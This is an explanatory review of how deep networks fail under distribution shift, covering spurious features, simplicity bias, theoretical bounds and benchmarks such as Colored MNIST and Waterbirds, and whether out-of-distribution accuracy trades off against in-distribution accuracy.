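# Out-of-distribution failure in deep networks, and whether accuracy on shifted data costs accuracy on familiar data

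## Distribution shift and the three meanings of a trade-off

A deep network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of an animal, by passing it through many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights by training the network on labelled examples, then test it on other examples from the same collection. In use, it receives different data, for example after a hospital changes its scanner or a wildlife camera moves to another forest. A difference between the training data and the later data is called a distribution shift, and deep networks often lose accuracy after one. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) judge networks that lose accuracy in this way untrustworthy for risk-sensitive uses.

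Researchers have many methods for raising accuracy on shifted data, but they still disagree about whether doing so must lower accuracy on familiar data. Some of the evidence conflicts, and some only appears to conflict because people use "trade-off" to mean three different things.

### What a held-out test guarantees

The training data come from a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label. The standard assumption in machine learning is that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same $D$ and that, for someone who knows $D$, seeing some examples doesn't help predict the next.

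Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Among the models $f$ in some class $\mathcal{F}$ (all possible settings of one network's weights, say), it looks for the one with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how bad an answer is. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that developers want a low average loss over everything $D$ could produce, and use the average over the training examples as an estimate. That estimate can be poor, because a network that had only memorised its training examples would be perfect on them but might have to guess at anything new. Developers therefore hold some examples back for testing.

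ID accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on a new example from $D$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) = y]$$

The share of correct answers on $m$ held-out examples estimates ID accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for the estimate to be valid: the test examples are independent of the model, they are an i.i.d. sample, and there are enough of them. Hoeffding's inequality can be used to calculate how many are enough. The chance that the test score overstates ID accuracy by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$, so limiting that chance to 5% for $t = 0.01$ takes about 15,000 examples. *Generalization in Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, compares this with the 10,000 given by a rougher large-sample calculation. Independence from the model is easy to lose, because a developer who uses one model's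 test score when designing the next leaks information from the test set into the design.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the network reaches its answers. It might use the animal's shape or the grass behind the animal, and 15,000 examples would settle its accuracy on $D$ either way. But the only thing that connects the test score with later performance is that both concern the same $D$. If the later data come from another source $D'$, the quantity of interest is OOD accuracy,

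$$\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,[f(x) = y]$$

and the held-out score estimates something else. A larger test set from $D$ only pins down the wrong number more precisely.

Theory does offer a bound. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, quote its usual form:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions, for instance the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to the same event. With a distance of 0.3, an ID accuracy of 95% is compatible with any OOD accuracy from 65% to 100%. If a computer can tell almost without error which of two hospitals a tissue slide came from, the distance is close to 1, and the bound then excludes practically nothing.

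No guarantee of accuracy on $D'$ is possible without some assumption about how $D'$ relates to $D$. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" is relabelled "dog" and vice versa. A perfect classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to zero, and the change cannot be detected from the unlabelled pictures.

All of this is about OOD generalisation, which means answering correctly on data from a new source. OOD detection, the subject of the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), means identifying unfamiliar inputs so that the system can decline to answer them.

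### Kinds of shift

A distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$ can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes. In the table below, $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ is the shifted one. The first three examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift* and the last from *MetaShift* (2022), a collection of image datasets for studying changes of context.

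| Kind of shift | Training data | Later data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | Photographs of cats and dogs in training, cartoons of them later |
| Label shift | $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | $q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | A disease becomes commoner while its symptoms stay the same |
| Changed relation between input and label (concept shift) | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | The same soft drink has a different name in another part of the United States |
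| Subpopulation shift | $\sum_k \alpha_k\, p_k(x,y)$ | $\sum_k \beta_k\, p_k(x,y)$ | Mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs in training, equal numbers of each kind later |

Covariate shift doesn't change the correct label for any input, so a single rule can be right on both the original and the shifted data if the model class contains that rule and training finds it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change in how labels depend on inputs the hardest type of shift for any learning method, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. If the same input has one correct label before the shift and another after it, a model that receives only the input must be wrong on at least one of the two datasets.

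In subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same and only their shares change, from $\alpha_k$ to $\beta_k$. Average accuracy therefore changes by $\sum_k (\beta_k - \alpha_k)\,\mathrm{acc}_k$, where $\mathrm{acc}_k$ is the accuracy on group $k$. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) concludes, for expected loss, that the damage depends on how far the shares move, how much the loss differs between groups, and whether the shares move towards groups where the model does badly. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the usual pictures (indoor cats, outdoor dogs) and 60% of the unusual ones. Its average accuracy is 93.25% when 5% of the pictures are unusual and 77.5% when half are, although the classifier has not changed. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 60% in both cases.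 *Mind the GAP* (2024) treats worst-group accuracy as the natural target because the later shares are unknown at training time.

A harsher version of the shift tests a model on entirely different groups from those in training. In the *BREEDS* benchmarks (2020), the class "dog" contains one set of breeds in training and another in the test.

Real shifts usually combine more than one of the types in the table. A new hospital can bring different machines, a different share of ill patients and different diagnostic habits at once.

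### Spurious and robust features

A feature is any property of the input that a model can use. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) retells the usual example, in which a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. The network then mistakes a cow on a yellow background for a camel. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data, but that relation disappears or reverses after the shift. The animal's shape is a robust feature because its relation to the label stays the same.

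Both terms are relative to a shift. If every later photograph also came from a pasture or a desert, the background would work well as a predictor. In statistics, by contrast, "spurious" means non-causal, and a correlation can be spurious in one sense but not the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable, so a model could use brightness to predict tides. In their review of machine-learning papers, they found very few that used a causal definition.

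*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a medical example of how easily data collection can create such a feature. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption. It would also have scored almost perfectly on held-out data from the same collection.

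A spurious correlation in the data does not prove that a given network relies on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model does. But ERM does nothing to discourage this reliance. If the background carries some information about the label that the network cannot get from the shape, using it lowers the average loss on $D$. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe the worst case, in which two classes swap backgrounds after the shift. Relying more on the background then raises a model's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy.

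### Three senses of "trade-off"

*Correlation across models* describes whether, among models already trained, those with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher or lower OOD accuracy. The *cost of a setting* is the ID accuracy a developer loses by changing a method or setting to raise OOD accuracy, with everything else held fixed. An *unavoidable trade-off* exists for a class $\mathcal{F}$ when no model in $\mathcal{F}$ is best on both distributions. This is a much stronger claim because it covers every model in the class, including those nobody has trained.

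Four invented models are enough to show that these are separate questions.

| Model | Training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small network, ERM | 80% | 60% |
| B | Medium network, ERM | 88% | 70% |
| C | As B, but counting rare groups more heavily in the loss | 85% | 75% |
| D | Large network, ERM | 94% | 82% |

Across the four models, ID and OOD accuracy rise together, with a correlation coefficient of about 0.90. This correlation mostly reflects the difference between small and large networks, so it does not show that a developer can gain OOD accuracy without losing ID accuracy. Moving from B to C raises OOD accuracy by five points but lowers ID accuracy by three, so the correlation across those two models alone is perfectly negative.

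The trade-off between B and C is avoidable, because model D is more accurate than either on both familiar and shifted data. If memory or money rules out large networks, only medium ones are relevant, and the table doesn't show whether the trade-off is avoidable among those. A medium network with accuracies of 90% and 78% may exist that nobody has found.

The opposite mistake is to take D as proof that any trade-off can be avoided. Adding a model E with 96% and 79% lowers the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.88, but now none of the five models is best on both distributions. Accuracy on the two distributions can therefore be strongly correlated across the whole range even if there is a trade-off among the top models, where it matters most to a developer choosing the best one available.

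### Reading the scatter plot

Most of the evidence on correlation across models consists of scatter plots of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues train many models on samples from $D$, varying factors such as the architecture, the random seed and the amount of data, and test each model on one test set from $D$ and one from $D'$. They then plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. They also stretch both axes near 0% and 100%, which makes the trends straighter. Models on the diagonal are equally accurate on both test sets, and models below it are less accurate on the one from $D'$.

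Teney and colleagues distinguish several patterns in plots of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. A rising line suggests a mild shift, where improving ID accuracy also improves OOD accuracy. A vertical band means that models with similar ID accuracy differ widely after the shift, so the training data do not determine which features a model uses. Miller and colleagues found something close to this with breast-tissue slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% OOD accuracy, which is chance on that task, to 95%. A flat line near the bottom means that nothing the models learned transfers to the shifted data. Some plots have no clear trend. In a falling line, the model with the best ID accuracy does not have the best OOD accuracy.

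The other two senses of trade-off look different on the same plot. A change of setting that raises OOD accuracy but lowers ID accuracy is an arrow pointing up and to the left, like the one from B to C in the invented example. Point C also lies above the line through the ERM models, and researchers call its vertical distance from that line effective robustness. An unavoidable trade-off is a limit on how far toward the upper right any model can get. The plot is weakest as evidence for this sense, because an empty upper right corner may mean that no such model can exist or only that nobody has trained one. Teney and colleagues found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose in their tissue-slide experiments, but they allow for the second possibility, noting that other methods, which build in extra knowledge of the task, exceed both their highest ID and their highest OOD accuracy.

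They also point out that the choice of models can easily affect the observed relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. A researcher who keeps only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy sees a narrow range of ID accuracies and has already discarded any model that gave up some ID accuracy for higher OOD accuracy.

### Which evidence bears on which question

A proof can establish or rule out an unavoidable trade-off, but only for the class of models and the shift it assumes. It also explains why training might favour a spurious feature. Laboratory tests show whether real networks rely on such a feature, because the experimenter plants the misleading cue and so knows which feature is spurious. Medical case reports show that these failures happen in practice, usually with several possible causes.

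The evidence for correlation across models comes from surveys of many trained models and from re-analyses that check whether the choice of models produced the pattern. Measuring how much accuracy on familiar data a model loses when a training setting changes requires controlled trials. These train the same network on the same data with and without reweighting, with ordinary training or a method that uses several domains, or with all of a pretrained model's weights free to change or only a few. Experiments on language models try to measure the same loss, but this is harder because the pretraining text covers so much that "familiar data" has no clear boundary, and a model may lose a skill that nobody thought to test.

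## Proofs and small models: why networks fail after a shift, and when a trade-off cannot be avoided

### Bounds on the gap between ID and OOD accuracy

The distance bound that Miller and colleagues quote applies to each model separately, so it doesn't restrict how models rank against one another. With a distance of 0.3, a model with 95% ID accuracy may have 65% OOD accuracy, while another with 85% ID accuracy has 90% OOD accuracy. Across models, the bound therefore allows OOD accuracy to rise as ID accuracy rises, to fall, or to show no pattern.

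Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an older version and raised two objections to it themselves. Nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also takes the largest difference over every possible event, although the only events that matter are those on which a classifier in the chosen class could err. They therefore replaced it with a distance $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ that considers only the inputs on which two classifiers in $\mathcal{F}$ disagree. One can estimate a distance of this kind from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. Without the terms for sampling error, their bound is

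$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(f) \le \mathrm{err}_{D}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{F}}(D, D') + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{F}}\,[\mathrm{err}_{D}(h) + \mathrm{err}_{D'}(h)]$$

where err is one minus accuracy.

The term $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that a single model in the class can make on the two distributions. If it is large, no model does well on both, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on $D$ alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for $D'$. $\lambda$ can be large without a trade-off, because the task may be noisy on both distributions. A trade-off is unavoidable when $\lambda$ exceeds the lowest error any model in the class reaches on $D$ plus the lowest error any model in the class, possibly a different one, reaches on $D'$. Checking this takes labelled data from $D'$, which developers usually lack.

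Another way to get a guarantee is to assume that the training sources and the later source are all random draws from one common pool of sources. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound on the average loss over such a pool. It contains the term $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of training sources, so more examples from the same sources do not shrink it. With four sources and 90% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this term alone is about 2.0, which is above the maximum possible loss of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,660 sources. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call the assumption of a common pool pointless in most practical settings, where there are no more than three or four training sources. The bound is more useful as qualitative advice, because its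 complexity terms favour simpler models for unseen sources than for familiar ones.

### A worked example with two features

An invented task shows how the same two features can produce opposite patterns. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a model receives two numbers,

$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = s\,y + \varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal noise. The relation between $x_1$ and the label never changes, so $x_1$ is the robust feature. The relation between $x_2$ and the label has strength $s$, which is 1 in training and may be different later. The classifier answers with the sign of $x_1 + t\,x_2$, so $t$ measures its reliance on $x_2$.

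When $y = +1$, the sum $x_1 + t\,x_2$ has mean $1 + st$ and variance $1 + t^2$. The answer is right when the sum is positive, and the case $y = -1$ is a mirror image. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + st}{\sqrt{1 + t^2}}\right)$$

which is largest at $t = s$. Training data with $s = 1$ therefore lead to $t = 1$.

| Reliance on $x_2$ | ID accuracy ($s = 1$) | After a mild shift ($s = 0.5$) | After a reversal ($s = -1$) |
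|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $t = 0.5$ | 91.0% | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| $t = 1$ | 92.1% | 85.6% | 50.0% |

After the reversal, ignoring $x_2$ raises OOD accuracy by 34 points and lowers ID accuracy by 8. Models with values of $t$ between 0 and 1 would form a falling line on a scatter plot of OOD against ID accuracy. (Label noise can also produce such a line.) After the mild shift, the same models would form a hump, because OOD accuracy rises until $t = 0.5$ and then declines slightly. Relying fully on $x_2$ is better than ignoring it as long as $s$ stays above $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. A developer who removes every feature whose relation to the label might weaken can therefore lose accuracy on both distributions.

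The example also shows that we can learn little about a particular model from the distance between distributions. For the reversal, the total variation distance is 0.683. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only $x_2$ falls from 84.1% to 15.9%, the largest gap the bound allows, while a classifier that uses only $x_1$ has no gap.

After the reversal, no classifier of any form can avoid the trade-off. In an equal mix of original and reversed data, $x_2$ carries no information about the label, so the best possible classifier uses only the sign of $x_1$. Its errors on the two distributions add up to 31.7%, which is therefore the value of $\lambda$. Two separate classifiers, one for each distribution, would make 7.9% error each, or 15.7% together. After the mild shift, the best single classifier of the form above has a total error of 21.6%, against 21.0% for two separate ones, so the trade-off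 still exists but adds only about half a percentage point to the total error.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove a general result that explains why the classifier with $t = 0$ scores the same everywhere. They assume that the shift changes only the link between the label and a spurious attribute, while the shares of the labels and the distribution of inputs with a given label and attribute stay the same. If a model's output is independent of the attribute once the label is known, its expected loss is then the same before and after the shift. They also argue that this independence does not contradict in-distribution generalisation, by which they mean the gap between the loss on training examples and on new examples from the same source. That gap does not measure ID accuracy, which independence lowers by eight points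 in the example.

A spurious feature can hurt OOD performance even if its relationship with the target doesn't reverse. Teney and colleagues analyse linear regression with spurious features that equal the target plus noise, where only the amount of noise differs between data sources. If the noise changes enough, adding one more spurious feature lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss. They expect ID and OOD performance to be inversely correlated mainly under large shifts, because a larger shift makes more features misleading, but they describe this link to shift size as informal.

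### Reliance on a feature that the task does not require

In the two-feature example, using $x_2$ is sensible on the training data because it supplies information that $x_1$ lacks. That doesn't explain why a model would use the background to tell cows from camels, since their shape is enough. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore study tasks in which the robust features determine the label perfectly. These features also have the same distribution before and after the shift, and are independent of the spurious feature once the label is known. The spurious feature takes two values in training, like a green or yellow background, and has its own coordinate in the input, so a model doesn't have to separate it from the other features.

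They start with the simplest such task, in which the robust feature equals the label and the background agrees with the label with probability $p$. They fit a max-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This classifier ignores the background for every $p$ below 1, so a correlation in the data does not by itself explain the failure.

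Real images vary within each class, and this changes the result. On handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating the classes takes larger weights as the number of training examples grows. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the robust features that separate all the examples, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest that separate only the minority, meaning cows on sand and camels on grass. The minority contains few examples, so $w_{\min}$ is much smaller. A classifier can then get by with smaller weights overall if it uses the background for the majority and the robust features for the minority. The authors call this imbalance a geometric skew. If the background takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, and $r$ is the ratio of the lengths of $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\text{all}}$, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

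$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then changes an example's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example that scored 1. If the minority requires weights as large as the whole dataset does, $r$ is 1 and the upper limit is zero.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adds a statistical skew. It changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and on the simplest task it would eventually reach the max-margin classifier that ignores the background. At first, all examples have about the same loss, so each step increases the background weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, which is 0.9 when $p = 0.95$. Once the model classifies the examples correctly, the gradients become tiny, so later steps correct this weight very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that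 the background's contribution, relative to that of the robust features, declines in proportion to $1/\ln(\text{training time})$, with a factor that is larger for higher $p$. Halving this relative contribution therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

To separate the two skews in neural networks, one experiment used two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. The agreeing images were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry, so any added reliance on the cue had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue. The fact that duplicates leave the geometry unchanged also helps explain why reweighting can lose its effect in long training.

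In all these tasks, some model makes no errors on either distribution, so the failure comes from training and the trade-off is avoidable. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. For deep networks, the proofs are only a guide. The researchers observed the growth of the weights but did not derive it, though they suspect it occurs because larger samples contain more hard examples. They also list causes of failure outside their tasks, such as robust features that are themselves unstable, and conclude that no single mechanism accounts for every case.

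Even finding the spurious feature can be difficult. In one experiment, most pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. A deep network still lost at least 20 points of accuracy when all the test pictures had the green tint. The paper traces the loss to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which a person would not notice.

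### Simplicity bias

The spurious feature in Nagarajan and colleagues' proofs is no easier to use than the robust ones. In practice, spurious features are often easier to use, since grass is easier to recognise than a cow. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. It defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. For a simple feature, one threshold separates the classes. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in several bands, so the boundary needs more pieces.

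Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The data have one simple feature, one three-band feature and many features of pure noise. Either of the first two is enough for perfect accuracy. After a few training steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, but its weights on the three-band feature have barely moved from their random starting values. With $d$ features in all, the weights on the simple feature are about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than those on the three-band feature, ignoring logarithmic factors. This remains true when the simple feature separates the classes by a much narrower margin.

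The margin has opposite roles in the two theories. Nagarajan and colleagues show how seeking a large margin can lead a linear classifier to use the spurious feature. In Shah and colleagues' data, a network would have to use every predictive feature to reach the largest margin, and it doesn't. A training method that only enlarges the margin may therefore help with the problem Shah and colleagues describe but not with the one Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

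Shah and colleagues found the same preference in larger networks. They made images by stacking a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test examples had no effect on the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. The photographs were also informative, since one of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on them alone. In another experiment, with synthetic data, a network relied on a single simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones that predicted the label equally well.

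The bias toward simple features can also lower ID accuracy. In one experiment, the simple feature was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while several complex features each allowed 100%. The networks relied on the noisy feature and reached about 95% on new data from the same source. Searching over learning rates and other settings did not improve this result. Without the noisy feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%. In this case there is no trade-off, because using more of the complex features would raise ID accuracy and also protect the model if the simple feature changed.

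These results all depend on data in which the experimenter decides what counts as a feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are the simple ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier work for lacking a general definition of a feature, and gives a definition and proofs for networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the proofs to another small model.

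Recent work treats the bias as not always harmful. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses optimal compression theory to predict which features a network will rely on at each amount of training data, and these may differ between small and large datasets. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with Muon, a newer rule for updating weights. Both were trained on images of handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and the bias favoured it. Muon learned both features at once, and did better when the pixel was bright. Changing the optimiser can therefore help or hurt, depending on which feature dominates.

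A more direct remedy is to force a network to learn additional features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes training a network, identifying the dominant directions in its weights, and training again with those directions blocked. The method recovered more diverse features in one deliberately difficult test, but it is not yet known whether it works for larger networks.

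### Failures that need no spurious correlation

The explanations so far all involve a feature that predicts the label in the training data. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove that a network can also fail because of background features that have no relation to the label. In their model, each input is a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the label, and background features, whose strength is independent of it. The core features alone are enough for perfect classification. Background strengths lie between 0 and 1 in training and between $-1$ and 0 after the shift.

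The problem starts in the hidden units, where random initial weights make some units respond slightly more to one class. Training amplifies the difference until such a unit is active almost only for that class. A ReLU unit's weights change only on examples that activate it. Suppose, for illustration, that a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes, and that a unit is active for 99% of cows and 5% of camels. The cow examples raise the unit's background weight by about $0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.495$, and the camel examples lower it by only $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$. The weight therefore grows even though the background is equally common in both classes. When the background later changes sign, it lowers the unit's input and can switch the unit off, and the network then loses the core features that the unit also carries.

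For a two-layer network trained by SGD, Zhang and colleagues prove that the ID loss approaches zero while the OOD loss remains substantial, even with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. If they replace the ReLU with a linear function, every unit responds to both classes, whose effects on the background weights cancel, so those weights stay close to zero. A linear network would therefore be accurate on both distributions, so the trade-off is again avoidable. The theorem assumes two balanced classes, features at right angles, a fixed output layer and training from scratch. In simulations, the effect also appeared with other activation functions and optimisers.

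Zhang and colleagues' evidence from deep networks is suggestive but allows other explanations. They trained new image networks to reproduce the internal representations of pretrained ones, including CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. The copies had similar ID accuracy to the originals. On test sets related to ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the copies closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the remaining gap, because they should affect a copy and its original alike. But the copies learned only from familiar images, so a copy could reproduce the original's response to a cow by detecting grass. The difference would appear only after the shift.

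A more specific test supports their mechanism. When they added red borders that were unrelated to the label to training photographs, the features a deep network learned showed visible differences in colour. Restricting weight changes to the directions of the core features should prevent the problem, but nobody knows how to find those directions in real data. They conjecture, but have not proved, that diverse pretraining helps by representing background features more linearly. Their theory does not cover cases where fine-tuning distorts features a network already has.

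Networks can also fail because an input lies outside the range of the training data. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each, and the outermost regions extend forever. Suppose a network has learned $x^2$ on inputs up to 4, and its last linear piece matches the height and slope of the curve there. At 10 it returns 64 instead of 100. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the established results on this limit and draws the much stronger conclusion that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This condition is too strict for classification, where an answer is right whenever the score falls on the correct side of the boundary. In the two-feature example, the classifier that uses only $x_1$ keeps its 84.1% accuracy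 after every change in $s$, although it does not represent how $x_2$ arises.

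## Laboratory tests that plant a misleading cue

It is hard to tell from ordinary data which features a network relies on, because many features change together. In photographs of animals, for example, the background changes along with the light, the camera and the animal's pose. To test one feature separately, an experimenter can add a cue that predicts the label in the training data, then remove or reverse it in the test data and change nothing else. If accuracy falls, the network was using the cue. The experimenter can also leave the training data unchanged, pick a cue they already contain, and build test examples in which that cue points to the wrong answer.

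These tests look for a behaviour called shortcut learning. The underlying problem, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes it, is that many rules can score well on data from the training source, but only some of them are what the developer intended.

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned it into a task with two labels, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They also coloured every digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of one set of training images and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images.

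| | Training sources | Test source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that follows the colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Rule that follows the digit (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network, ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The calculated 85% assumes equal numbers of images from the two training sets. No classifier could do better on new images from that mixture, because when colour and digit disagree, the colour is right about two times in three. The network's 87.4% therefore seems to come partly from memorised training labels.

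The network did roughly what its training data rewarded. Ignoring the colour lowers ID accuracy by ten points and raises accuracy after the reversal by 65 points. This trade-off is unavoidable, as in the two-feature example with a reversed cue. Arjovsky and colleagues created it deliberately to test a method that finds stable cues by comparing several training sources.

In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) used a version with four colours in which networks don't need colour to predict the label. When colour carried no information about the label, the best of their five networks reached 98.0% in-distribution accuracy, so it must have relied on the shapes. When they linked colours to labels in the training data and changed the link in the test data, average accuracy fell from 97.6% to 0.3%. Nagarajan and colleagues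 set out to explain failures of this kind.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a photographic task of the same kind. They cut out birds and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

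| Bird | Background | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | about 3,490 |
| Waterbird | Water | about 1,060 |
| Landbird | Water | about 180 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 |

Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on these images. After ordinary training it classified every training image correctly. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, accuracy on the other three together was about 97.7%. Waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the training data, so even complete failure on them would lower the average by only about one percentage point.

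A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on both rare groups. After one pass through the training data, the network was close to this, scoring 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Longer training raised both figures. This fits the account in which gradient descent makes the network rely on the background early and corrects the mistake slowly, although the experiment did not measure the weights involved.

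Unlike Colored MNIST, Waterbirds has no deliberate label noise, and the bird is visible in every picture, so nothing in its construction prevents a model from being accurate on all four groups. Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset to test how close a network could get to that if training focused on the group with the highest loss.

### Texture against shape

A cat has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network trained on ordinary photographs can use either to recognise it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or texture. (A convolutional network, or CNN, applies the same small filters all over an image.) They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's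 skin. All four networks had correctly recognised the original objects and textures.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. These figures exclude answers that matched neither, and a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks. The figures also measure preference rather than accuracy, because a cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label, which the human participants knew from their instructions.

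Texture predicts ImageNet labels well. When a network was restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, its top five guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these images, the restricted network had a top-five accuracy of 10.0%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

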